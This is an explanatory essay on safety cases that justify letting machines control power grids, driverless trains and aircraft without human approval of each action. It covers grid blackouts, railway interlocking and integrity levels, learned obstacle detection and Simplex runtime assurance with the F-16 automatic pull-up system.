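# Assuring autonomous control of shared networks without human approval of each action

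## Safety cases, human approval and shared networks

Machines adjust power grids, railways, airspace, telecoms networks and cloud platforms from moment to moment. A person must approve some of these adjustments first. For others, people decide in advance what the machine may do and under which conditions, and it acts alone within those limits. This arrangement is called bounded autonomy. The controller is the component that chooses the actions, whether it follows fixed rules, solves an optimisation problem or runs a learned model.

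The usual reason for bounded autonomy is speed. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) gives the example of balancing load on a power grid within milliseconds, which people are physically too slow to do. If no person reviews an action before it happens, the grounds for trusting it must be set out beforehand in a form that someone else can inspect, which in much of safety-critical engineering is a safety case.

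### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The regulator set goals and left the operator to show how it met them. The offshore oil and railway industries adopted the same approach after their own disasters in the late 1980s.

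Whoever wants to run the system bears the burden of proof. Under the starting assumption described in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a system counts as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. Typically the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. The case must also reach a conclusion about outcomes, because a system can hurt people even if its developer followed the standard and tested it thoroughly.

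*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard names for the parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result or a log. The argument is the reasoning for accepting a claim on the basis of evidence or smaller claims.

Take a feeder, the line that carries power from a substation to a few hundred homes, some with solar panels on the roof. Strong sun pushes the voltage up and the evening peak pulls it down. A controller corrects this by changing the winding ratio of the substation transformer and by sending new settings to a few large inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels to the line. Before any change takes effect, a separate checker computes the voltage that would result at each home and blocks the change if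 one of them would leave the permitted band. A small claim tree for this controller might look like this:

```
TOP CLAIM  The controller is acceptably safe on this feeder as wired today.
 |
 +- CLAIM 1  None of its actions pushes a home's voltage out of the band.
 |   |
 |   +- 1a  The checker blocks every action whose predicted voltage
 |   |      lies outside the band.
 |   |      Evidence: proof of the checker's logic; tests with bad commands.
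 |   |
 |   +- 1b  The predicted voltage is close to the real voltage.
 |          Evidence: a year of meter readings set against predictions.
 |
 +- CLAIM 2  If the controller or its data link fails, the feeder
 |           settles on fixed settings that are safe.
 |           Evidence: trials that cut the link at peak sun and peak load.
 |
 +- CLAIM 3  Its actions cause no trouble beyond the substation.
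 |           Evidence: a study that the transmission operator reviewed.
 |
 +- ASSUMPTION  Claims 1 to 3 cover every way the controller can do harm.
                Evidence: a hazard analysis.
```

The assumption at the bottom, that the list of claims is complete, is more important than its position suggests. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) calls for each step to be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. Claims 1 to 3 entail the top claim only if the list is complete, and completeness itself needs support, which nobody has early in a design. The paper suggests writing the assumption into the tree anyway, with nothing under it, so that the gap stays visible.

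A defeater is anything that would weaken or overturn a claim. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, which fails if there is unexpected wind shear higher up. The paper traces defeaters to wrong assumptions, incomplete evidence, gaps in the stated context, requirements that no system could meet, and interactions that nobody foresaw. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish defeaters that undercut a claim from those that rebut it. If forty homes on the feeder bought electric cars after the year of meter readings, that undercuts claim 1b, because the readings no longer show that the claim is true, although it may be. A log from one evening with a home's voltage far from its predicted value rebuts the claim by showing that it is false.

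Undercutting is easy to miss, because evidence can look strong and carry almost no weight. What counts is how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Among the measures that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss is one by Kemeny and Oppenheim. For a claim c and evidence e it is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)),

which is near zero for weak evidence and negative for counterevidence. Suppose the checker passes a thousand simulated days, and the simulator contains the same map of the feeder as the checker. A sound checker would pass with probability 0.95, say. A checker with a wrong map would pass with probability 0.90, because the simulator has the same wrong map. The measure comes to 0.03. Replace the simulator with measurements from the street, so that a checker with a wrong map passes only one time in ten, and it comes to 0.81. (The numbers are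 invented. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting figures on such judgements, and recommend the comparison for the questions it forces.)

According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the team either refutes a defeater with evidence or sustains it and must then change the argument or the system. Some doubts remain at the end as accepted residual doubts. The case does not support its top claim until the team has settled every doubt, so the tree keeps changing. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), one doubt leads to new claims, another to fresh evidence under an old claim, and a third turns out not to apply.

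None of this guarantees a good result. A review after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006 showed how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise, and Habli and colleagues concede that critics have a point about the lack of robust evidence that the method works. Learned controllers are also harder to cover because, as Lee and colleagues observe, classical safety cases depend on systems that give the same output for the same input and do not change after review. A learned model may not meet either condition, particularly if an outside supplier updates it. This is a good reason to base claim 1 on the checker, because the argument then does not depend on predicting what the controller will propose.

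### How a grid stays up

The checker in the example tests only voltage. A controller with a wider remit has to respect several other quantities.

Frequency is the number of cycles alternating current completes per second, nominally 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America, and it is nearly the same across a whole interconnected grid. It falls when consumption exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds consumption. Generators disconnect automatically when frequency moves too far from its nominal value, so a shortage of generation can cause more generators to disconnect and make the shortage worse.

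Voltage varies across a network, and operators control it mainly with reactive power, the part of the power flow that moves back and forth in every cycle to sustain the electric and magnetic fields in lines and machines. Supplying reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. After the blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal, an expert panel recommended a common range of 380 to 420 kV for Europe's 400 kV network, according to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026). POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that plants that had been absorbing reactive power disconnected that day, which raised the voltage and made more plants disconnect. The network lost more than 2.5 GW of generation in about 78 seconds.

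Each line has a rating, the most it can carry before heat makes the conductor sag or damages it. Protection equipment automatically disconnects the line if the flow exceeds a set value. Power divides over all available paths according to their electrical properties, so operators cannot simply choose which line carries it. UCTE's *Interim Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* (2006) says it is not unusual for physical flows to differ significantly from the schedules that traders agreed. (UCTE was the association of continental Europe's transmission operators, the companies that run the high-voltage grid.) When a line is disconnected, its flow immediately moves to the others.

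N-1 security is the rule that a grid must survive the loss of any single major component. Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 MW and each carries 600 MW. Neither is overloaded, but if one fails, the other has to take 1,200 MW and trips as well. To be N-1 secure, the pair can carry at most 1,000 MW in total, which is half their combined rating. A safety case for a grid controller therefore needs to show both that the grid is within its limits now and that it would stay within them after the next failure.

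All these checks depend on knowing the state of the grid, which no one measures completely. Operators work from a state estimate, which combines incomplete measurements with a model of the network to calculate voltages and flows. In 2006 most of UCTE's transmission operators had no real-time data on generators connected to the local distribution grids. pv magazine reports that in 2025 Spain's operators lacked a real-time view of the gap between the reactive power that the system needed and what generators supplied, and that distribution companies had no actual production figures for generators below 1 MW, mostly rooftop solar. The gaps in the data were much the same in both years, and a checker that works from the state estimate lacks the same information.

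### What a human approver is supposed to do

People can oversee a controller in three ways. Under per-action approval, a person must accept each action before it takes effect. Under supervision, a person watches the controller act and can stop or override it. Under advance approval of limits, people set the permitted actions and conditions but take no part in individual decisions. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish most sharply between per-action approval and supervision, because the human's consent is part of the decision only under per-action approval. A supervised controller therefore still acts when the person looks away, while one that needs approval for each action does not.

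They recommend that people approve each high-consequence decision, such as restoring service or reconfiguring a network. On 4 November 2006, people made such a decision and it led to a large power failure. The German operator E.ON Netz had planned to disconnect a double-circuit 380 kV line, Conneforde–Diele, in the early hours of 5 November. It moved the switching forward to the previous evening and told its neighbours very late. After the switching, the flow on another line, Landesbergen–Wehrendorf, was so close to the protection setting at one end that a small further change set off a cascade. According to UCTE's *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, the continental grid split into three areas, frequency in the west dropped sharply, and more than 15 million households lost supply.

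So a human approver was present, but the protection that approval should provide was missing. The two UCTE reports list the tasks that the control room left undone, which is useful here because under bounded autonomy something else has to do each one.

| The approver's work | What E.ON Netz did in 2006 | What must replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Test the grid against the next failure | Judged the situation from experience, with no numerical N-1 calculation | An N-1 calculation before each action, or limits tight enough to make it unnecessary |
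| Look some hours ahead | Did not analyse how conditions might change | Margins in the limits for forecast errors and changing flows |
| Know the neighbours' limits | Overlooked that protection settings differed at the two ends of the critical line | Limits that include the neighbours' equipment |
| Tell those whom the action affects | Gave notice of the new time very late | Automatic notice, or a standing agreement on what needs none |
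| Have a way back | Took no adequate measures to reduce the flow | A fallback state that engineers have tested |

Most of this is calculation, and UCTE recommended that operators run N-1 simulations regularly and feed the results into their alarm systems. It is harder to hand over the judgment of an experienced operator, who may notice that a situation is odd and refuse to act even when no rule forbids the action. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that people fill in the details of incompletely specified goals using an understanding of context that machines lack. In a safety case, this judgment is replaced by a claim that the controller will stay within the conditions for which people approved it, or will remain safe when it leaves them. People do not exercise this judgment reliably either, especially under stress and a stream of alarms,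 so a fair comparison measures the controller against how approvers actually perform.

### Controller, checker and fallback

McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous system as repeating a cycle in which it senses its surroundings, builds a picture of them, decides what to do and acts. The controller makes the decisions. Before the system acts, a checker (also called a gate, shield or monitor) blocks or replaces an action that would break a limit. The checker can be much simpler than the controller, because judging one proposed action is usually easier than finding the best one.

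If the checker blocks an action or the controller stops working, the system needs a fallback state, which is a condition it can always reach and safely remain in. McDermid and colleagues treat this as a separate stage of assurance because handing control back to a person is sometimes impractical. A train, for example, can brake to a halt. The feeder can hold a fixed transformer setting, but a setting that suits a cloudy morning may be wrong by noon, so the engineers have to show that it is safe across the whole range of sun and load.

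Separate components help only to the extent that they fail independently. A common-cause failure is a single fault that defeats two or more safeguards that were supposed to be independent. If the controller and checker each fail on one occasion in a thousand, and independently, both fail together on one occasion in a million. If one failure in ten has a cause that affects both, such as a faulty meter or a wrong network map, both fail together on about one occasion in ten thousand, a hundred times as often. Having different teams write the two programs in different languages does not remove the problem if both programs read the same state estimate.

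With these parts, engineers can argue for bounded autonomy in five main ways, and real safety cases often combine them:

- Enforced limits: a checker stops every action that would break a limit, so the quality of the controller matters less.
- A safe fallback: whatever goes wrong, the system can reach a safe condition and stay there.
- The operating record: the system has run for so long with so little harm that its accident rate must be low.
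- Comparison with an accepted system: it is at least as safe as something that people already tolerate, such as a human driver.
- Independent layers: several safeguards would have to fail at once before anyone came to harm.

A safety case based on enforced limits can be challenged on whether the checker's picture of the network is accurate. One based on independent layers can be challenged on whether a single cause could make several layers fail together. One based on comparison with a human or automated baseline has a less obvious weakness, because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the baseline itself has often never been certified.

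### What makes a network shared

The feeder is part of a network that many parties use, and each party's actions change conditions for the others. If the feeder were isolated, a bad controller could damage appliances in a few hundred homes but would affect nobody else.

Disturbances on a shared network can spread far from where they start. According to ERGEG, the European energy regulators' group at the time, the 2006 disturbance started in Germany but affected large parts of the interconnected European systems. The Iberian blackout of 2025 began with voltage changes and disconnections at particular sites and left more than 50 million people without power. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), by UCTE's successor ENTSO-E, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors and stresses that local developments can affect the whole system.

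Several parties also act at the same time, each for good reasons but with incomplete information. Half an hour before the 2025 collapse, operators in Spain and France responded to oscillations, which are slow swings of power between regions, by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. This damped the oscillations but, according to POWER, also raised Iberian voltages. In 2006, after the grid had split, some distribution companies began reconnecting customers without knowing the state of the wider system, while wind farms in the north-east reconnected automatically to an area that already had too much generation. A checker that tests one action against the present state does not detect the combined effect of simultaneous actions. If a line has room for another 100 MW and two controllers each add 80 MW, both checks pass and the line is overloaded.

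The people harmed often had no part in choosing the controller. Households in western Europe had no say in when E.ON Netz switched off its line. In Spain, some renewable plants disconnected early because their overvoltage protection was set below the regulatory limits. Disconnecting early may protect a plant's equipment, but the lost generation affected everyone connected to the grid. A railway that automates its trains controls the track and puts mainly its own passengers and staff at risk, whereas a grid company that writes a safety case is deciding what is "acceptably safe" partly on behalf of other companies' customers.

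For the feeder, this makes claim 3, about problems beyond the substation, the hardest to support. Part of the evidence is in other companies' control rooms, and it can go out of date even if nobody has changed the controller.

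## Driverless trains: a separate system checks every movement

Railways make a good first case because one company controls the track, and its signalling equipment has to clear every movement. Engineers grade trains by their level of automation. According to Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, a grade 3 train has no driver, but an attendant works the doors and can take over the driving. A grade 4 train has no driving staff on board, although a control centre can intervene.

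Driverless metros have run on closed tracks for more than ten years. Regional trains run on open tracks, where people walk across and trees fall. In *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß report on safe.trAIn, a German project that tried to work out a safety case for driverless regional trains. They found no product on the market for fully automatic operation on open tracks. Railways have already solved one part of the problem, which is keeping trains away from each other.

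### From a request to a movement

Suppose an unattended train stands at a platform and has to cross a junction to reach a branch line.

1. Traffic-control software requests a route from the platform to the next signal on the branch.
2. The interlocking, a safety computer that governs the junction, moves the points (the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another) and checks that they are in position and locked. It checks that the track along the route is clear, and that no route it has already set conflicts with this one.
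3. If every check passes, the interlocking locks the route, so that nobody can move the points under the train. The signalling system then issues a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a stated place and no further.
4. The train protection system on board calculates the highest speed from which the train can still stop before that place. If the train goes faster, the system applies the brakes.

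The equipment is built so that most faults stop trains. In a common design, a small current runs through the rails of each section of track, and a train's wheels short-circuit it. A broken wire also cuts the current, so the interlocking treats the section as occupied. A grid operator's state estimate has no such safe default, since a missing meter reading does not shift it toward a safer assumption.

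The last step is ordinary mechanics. A train that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops, so the highest speed from which it can stop within a distance d is

v = sqrt(2bd).

With a braking rate b of 0.8 m/s² and a remaining distance d of 500 metres, the speed limit v is about 28 m/s, or 102 km/h. With 125 metres left, the limit is about 14 m/s. The braking curve plots this limit against the remaining distance.

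A real braking curve is lower. Suppose the brakes take three seconds to act and the railway wants the train to stop 50 metres short. The train then has 450 metres to stop in and travels 3v metres before it starts to slow, so 3v + v²/1.6 = 450, which gives about 24.5 m/s, or 88 km/h. The braking rate, b, needs the most evidence. If wet leaves on the rails halve it, a train that starts braking at 28 m/s needs about 1,000 metres to stop, even if the software is correct. Railways therefore base the curve on a braking rate they can count on in poor conditions.

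### Why the software that requests routes needs little safety credit

The checks do not depend on who requested the route or why. If faulty traffic-control software requests a route to a platform where another train is standing, the interlocking detects that the track is occupied and rejects the request. It does so however often the software repeats the request, so the fault delays passengers but does not cause a collision.

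Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, describe a highly automated form of rescheduling that railway operators are exploring. The software monitors trains and tracks, decides how to deal with a delay and carries out the decision, for example by changing a train's speed, path or platform. Supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as which trains have priority, but nobody approves each action. With an interlocking in place, that approval isn't needed to prevent collisions.

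An interlocking typically has no information about how crowded a platform is or whether a diverted train is too tall for a bridge, so someone has to cover those hazards elsewhere. Its job is easier in one respect than that of some aircraft systems, which must switch to a verified fallback controller and keep flying. The interlocking only has to withhold permission and never has to drive the train.

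### Hazard rates and integrity levels

Under this argument, safety depends on the interlocking and the train protection rather than on the traffic-control software, so these two systems must hardly ever fail dangerously. Three European standards govern how engineers demonstrate this. EN 50126 covers the whole process from hazard analysis to decommissioning, EN 50129 covers the safety case for signalling equipment, and EN 50716 covers software.

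An analyst starts with a hazard, such as a movement authority over unlocked points, and works out how often, in occurrences per hour, the railway could tolerate it. The analyst divides this tolerable hazard rate among the functions that could cause the hazard, and each function's share determines its safety integrity level (SIL). For functions needed only occasionally, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 uses the probability of failure on demand instead of an hourly rate.

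| Integrity level | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

At 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, one interlocking would fail dangerously about once in 114,000 years, which is too rare for any test to confirm. Engineers can calculate a failure rate for hardware from the known failure rates of its components. They cannot do this for software, because it does not wear out and any mistake in it is there from the first day. The standards therefore set out methods for each level, with stricter specification, analysis, testing and independent review at the higher ones. This is reasonable for an interlocking because its rule is short enough for people to write down and check in full.

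The methods for a learned model are much less clear. Meller and colleagues reviewed more than 80 standards, drafts and other sources, and found that most had too little experience behind them to support a recommendation for a particular SIL. They say EN 50716 expressly recommends against using AI. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) say only that an annex to the standard describes the challenges in abstract terms. On either account, a developer cannot follow EN 50716 and expect a learned component to pass.

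### What level of risk is acceptable when nobody is looking out of the window

An interlocking can confirm that a route is clear of other trains, but not of people who have climbed over the fence. On German main lines, Deutsche Bahn's rules require the driver to watch the line, signals, level crossings and overhead wires for irregularities that could endanger the train. A driverless train needs obstacle detection instead, and safe.trAIn addressed two parts of it, detecting people on the track and detecting objects large enough to endanger the passengers.

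Europe's Common Safety Method for judging railway risks lets a company compare a new system with a reference system already in use, estimate the risk explicitly or, for much railway equipment, rely on established codes of practice. The safe.trAIn project could not rely on codes of practice because there were no standards or established processes for learned perception. It had planned an explicit risk analysis, but according to Meller and colleagues it decided to compare the hazards with those of a reference system, the human driver. They cite a 1993 study by Hinzen that put the driver's probability of error at 1%.

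The project's target for obstacle detection is also a 1% probability of failure on demand. Meller and colleagues equate this with SIL 2, although it is exactly the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Elsewhere in the report, they say safety experts derived the target from event trees, which trace how an initial event can lead to different outcomes. Both methods therefore give the same number, but this is reassuring only if the event trees did not start from the driver's error rate.

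The project measured failure per demand because a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year. If each train met exactly one a year, a train performing at the target would miss one obstacle in a century, and a fleet of 500 would miss five a year. That is about one miss per million hours for each train, roughly 100 to 1,000 times the failure rate that SIL 4 allows for an interlocking. The comparison with the driver makes such a target defensible, since railways have never had obstacle detection that meets SIL 4.

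### How safe.trAIn built its argument

The safety case follows the structure of EN 50129, with additions for machine learning. Meller and colleagues describe five parts, which are supposed to make up for one another's weaknesses:

- Process: the developers deal with every known safety concern specific to AI, from collecting data to running the train.
- Dissimilar redundancy: the train combines cameras with lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and learned detectors with conventional ones.
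- Causes: the developers show that the system reacts to the right features of a scene. They consider a complete explanation unrealistic and settle for evidence about components, such as maps of the parts of an image that influenced a result.
- Testing: the team tests components and the whole system, on real and synthetic data.
- Monitoring: while the train runs, further software looks for faults and for scenes unlike the training data.

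The process part is based on a list of 22 concerns. For each concern, engineers work out what it means for the particular train, derive verifiable requirements, and then apply measurements and countermeasures. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) demonstrates this method on the track detector, a model that marks which parts of a camera image are track. The rest of the system uses the track's position to divide the space ahead into an observation zone, a warning zone and a danger zone. Any object in the danger zone triggers an immediate safety reaction.

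Inaccurate data labels are one concern. If the people who prepared the training images had drawn the rails half a metre too far to the left, the model would learn to put the danger zone in the wrong place, and a person standing at the right edge of the real zone might count as outside it. The project split the goal of accurate labels into three sub-goals with verifiable requirements, and checked labels by hand and automatically. No standard specified how much inaccuracy was acceptable. Experts have to judge this because, as Zeller and Schnitzer concede, the effect of a given concern on the safety of the whole train may not be clear.

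One reason for redundancy is that several statistically independent channels are less likely than one to miss an obstacle. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) applies this to driverless freight trains. Two such channels that each miss one obstacle in ten would together miss one in a hundred, which meets the safe.trAIn target, unless a common cause such as fog makes both fail. Using different sensors and different kinds of algorithm is meant to make such shared failures rare.

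Letting any single channel stop the train also causes more unnecessary stops, because every channel adds its own false alarms. The project's sensor fusion therefore requires several sensors to detect some objects and accepts a single detection for others. Meller and colleagues describe this as a balance between safety and availability. The same trade-off arises in an interlocking when equipment fails, but much less often, because its sensors have a simpler task.

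### What the evidence supports

Recall is the share of real obstacles that a detector finds, so its probability of failure on demand is 1 minus recall. If the test encounters were independent and typical of real ones, 299 in a row without a miss would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below the target of 1% (0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05).

That is not many tests, but it is hard to make them independent and typical. Hundreds of camera frames from one approach to one dummy are closer to one independent test than to hundreds. Test runs on a working railway are also difficult to arrange, so safe.trAIn tested mainly in a virtual environment, using synthetic images and recordings of approaches to dummy people and cars on a site in Berlin. Meller and colleagues do not report the detectors' recall in their account of these tests.

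Testing organisations of the TÜV group, which were also partners in the project, assessed the concept and found the approach plausible and traceable, with reservations because the system was only a prototype. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* describes the company's contribution as deriving test criteria and assessing a sample safety case. The project did not attempt a complete one. This scrutiny is useful, but it gives considerably less assurance than an outside assessor approving a train for service.

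Zeller and Schnitzer, who work at Siemens, are frank about what remained unproved. The project could not show that results on synthetic images carry over to real ones, and they knew of no publication that had shown this sufficiently. It lacked methods to find the rare corner cases within the train's operating conditions and show that the detector copes with them. It did not address whether the developers had reduced the different kinds of uncertainty far enough, or whether the train could monitor them reliably. Methods exist to notice when conditions drift away from the training data, but nobody had applied them to this train. (They dismiss one further concern, that the obstacles themselves might change, on the ground that humans will not evolve during the life of a regional train.)

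These gaps affect the central claim of a 1% failure rate. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* lists problems with synthetic data among the most critical for this application, and some of the test evidence came from synthetic data. This weakens the support for the claim, though the detectors may still achieve that rate.

The project made more progress on the problem of models changing after review. Its development pipeline puts every change to a model or its data back through the assurance process and updates the affected parts of the safety case. This keeps the safety case current but cannot supply evidence that was missing from the start.

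### Driverless running on open lines

The clearest recent result on an open network comes from AutomatedTrain, a project of Siemens Mobility, Deutsche Bahn and others. According to the companies' account in Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation*, a Siemens train prepared and tested itself on command, then ran without a driver from the depot to its starting station, detecting and reacting to obstacles on the way.

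The task was much narrower than running a passenger service. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German railway's digitalisation programme, specifies trips without passengers at no more than 40 km/h. With the braking rate and three-second delay used above, a train stops in about 110 metres from that speed, compared with about 585 metres from 102 km/h. A detector for the slow trip can therefore have a much shorter range, and the train can still stop within that range. At main-line speeds, even a human driver often cannot stop within the distance they can see.

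According to Meller and colleagues, AutomatedTrain also uses no AI for obstacle detection. They say ARTE, a project on branch lines in Lower Saxony, relies mainly on deterministic technology for its safety functions. *Hochautomatisierte Zugsteuerung für Bahnstrecken ohne ETCS* (2025) describes the ARTE trials, in which Alstom, the German Aerospace Center and TU Berlin fitted existing trains with automatic driving, signal and obstacle detection, and remote control. So the trial that moved a driverless train on an open network did not address the question that safe.trAIn was meant to answer. That looks like sensible engineering, but the demonstration adds little to the case for learned detection at full speed.

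### Where the railway argument stops working

The safety argument for interlocking works because its rule fully covers one hazard, collisions between trains. If the points are locked, the track is clear and no conflicting route is set, trains that obey their movement authorities will not hit one another. Trackside sensors can check each condition. Obstacle detection has no such rule because nobody can list everything that might lie on a track. Meller and colleagues describe how hard it was to turn a driver's common-sense idea of an irregularity into sizes, distances and light levels. Metros mostly avoid the problem by closing off the track.

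It also matters that one infrastructure manager runs the interlocking and that every train needs its permission. Two requests for the same piece of track cannot both succeed, because granting one locks the track against the other. The two grid controllers in the earlier example each added 80 MW to a line with room for 100, and they had no shared system that could block one request because of the other.

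Everything else depends on the train being able to stop and remain safely where it is. AutomatedTrain's safety platform, for instance, puts the vehicle into a safe state after a malfunction. On open track, braking to a halt can be enough. Trains may also stop where nobody intended, as some did in Britain in 2019 after a fall in grid frequency halted them.

Stopping a train in a tunnel may be more dangerous than letting it continue. Suppose a fire breaks out on a train two kilometres from the exit. At 80 km/h, the train is outside in 90 seconds. If it stops, passengers walking at one metre per second need more than half an hour to get out, possibly in smoke, and at grade 4 there may be no staff to lead them. They may also climb down onto the other track, so the control centre has to stop trains there as well. The train should therefore usually keep going, but a rule that brakes it after any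 serious fault would prevent that.

A burning train can keep going only if the track ahead is clear. If another train is standing just beyond the tunnel exit, train protection will correctly stop the burning train inside the tunnel. One remedy is to let a train enter only when it has a clear run to the far side. If the interlocking enforces that rule, the original argument still holds, although the rule reduces capacity somewhat. If the railway leaves the rule to the traffic-control software, choosing which routes to request becomes a safety function, and that software needs its own safety case.

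## Aircraft: automatic recovery and collision avoidance

An aircraft cannot stop as a train can, so its fallback has to be a second controller, which has to be shown to be safe.

The standard design for this is the Simplex architecture. It pairs an unverified main controller that performs well with a fallback controller that performs less well but is simple enough to verify. A checker watches the aircraft's state and switches control to the fallback in time to keep the aircraft safe. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar arrangement on the Boeing 777, which runs a complex flight controller alongside a simpler one derived from the control laws of the older 747. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same design for AI, in which a monitor watches a learned controller and a verified controller is ready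 to take over.

### The states from which the fallback can recover

An aircraft cannot change course instantly, so the checker must act before the aircraft breaks a limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes admissible states from recoverable ones. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint. A set R of admissible states is recoverable if the fallback, starting from any state in R, keeps the aircraft in R from then on. An aircraft diving steeply ten metres above the ground is in an admissible state, because it has not hit anything, but not in a recoverable one.

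The checker makes a decision once per period, and its rule is short:

*Let the main controller act for the next period only if every state it could reach in that time lies in R. Otherwise switch to the fallback now.*

If the aircraft starts in R, it is still in R after one period, whichever controller was flying, and the same reasoning applies to every later period. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes an equivalent check of what would happen if the main controller acted for one more interval and the fallback acted from then on. The proof does not depend on how the main controller works, so that controller could be a neural network or a person.

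Take an aircraft that is descending at v = 50 m/s. Its fallback can slow the descent at a = 20 m/s², roughly what a 3 g pull achieves after gravity. Before it levels out it loses

v²/(2a) = 2,500/40 = 62.5 metres.

R therefore contains every state in which the height is at least v²/(2a). During the recovery, the height and the height still needed shrink at the same rate, so an aircraft that starts in R stays there. (This is the train's braking curve again, with the ground in place of the end of the movement authority.)

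If the checker runs every 0.1 seconds, the aircraft drops another 5 metres between checks. At 67 metres the aircraft could still recover, but by the next check it would be at 62 metres and could not. The switch must therefore come at 67.5 metres plus a margin.

The margin has several parts. The 5-metre figure is right only if the speed is constant, but the main controller might push the nose down. If it can add 20 m/s² of downward acceleration, the aircraft drops 5.1 metres in the period, reaches 52 m/s and then needs 67.6 metres to recover, so the switch has to come at 72.7 metres. An altimeter that reads ten metres too high adds another ten metres, and a fallback that needs a second to roll the wings level before it can pull up adds 50. The checker's computing time adds little by comparison. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*,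 Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built a checker for a small ground robot that took 4.13 milliseconds at worst. This aircraft would fall about 20 centimetres in that time.

Large margins restrict the main controller. Jäger and colleagues point out that if engineers underestimate the recoverable set, the checker switches too early and much of what the main controller can do goes unused, while overestimating the set makes the system unsafe.

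The set does not have to be calculated in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the fallback with checks while the system runs. Its case studies include groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks, in which the architecture provably prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. According to Jäger and colleagues, such checks are difficult to complete on time on a small onboard computer.

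### The F-16's automatic pull-up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they pass out under high g-forces, lose track of which way is up or fixate on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and NASA, and the system entered service in late 2014.

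The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with an onboard terrain map. According to DefenceTalk, when the predicted path touches the terrain profile, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear. The pilot, who corresponds to the unverified controller in Simplex, can end the manoeuvre at any time.

FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which documents open-source versions for other aircraft, lists three requirements in order of priority and says that the F-16 system uses the same ones:

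1. Do no harm. If the system cannot verify its attitude data, for example, it switches itself off, because it might otherwise pull an inverted aircraft into the ground.
2. Do not interfere. The system stays inactive unless a collision is imminent.
3. Avoid ground collisions.

The system's purpose comes last because pilots will turn off a system that keeps interrupting them, and it then protects nobody. This order also limits the claims that a safety case can support. An interlocking that lacks information stops the trains, whereas Auto GCAS in the same situation leaves the pilot to fly as if it were not there. So the main claim is that the aircraft is no more dangerous with the system than without it, which is easier to support than a claim that the aircraft will not hit the ground.

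The system avoids nuisance activations mainly by acting late. According to *Helping Pilots Avoid the Ground* (2007), it intervenes when the aircraft is within 1.5 seconds of the point of no return and the pilot has done nothing. By then, a pilot who was awake and knew where the ground was would already have pulled up. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base reports that engineers tested the system over more than 141 flight hours and 1,600 automatic recoveries. They flew profiles typical of past crashes to see whether it would act, and low-level runs to see whether it would stay inactive.

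### What the saves show

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of its Israeli arm said in December 2026 that the totals were at least that high, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). These are the manufacturer's counts, but the Air Force Safety Center confirmed two cases to Popular Science. Both pilots had passed out over Nevada, and the system started to pull up at about 2,600 feet (790 metres) in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. Both woke during the manoeuvre and helped to complete it. A 5 g pull gives about 39 m/s² after gravity, so by the formula above a descent at 250 m/s needs about 800 metres, which makes those heights less generous than they look.

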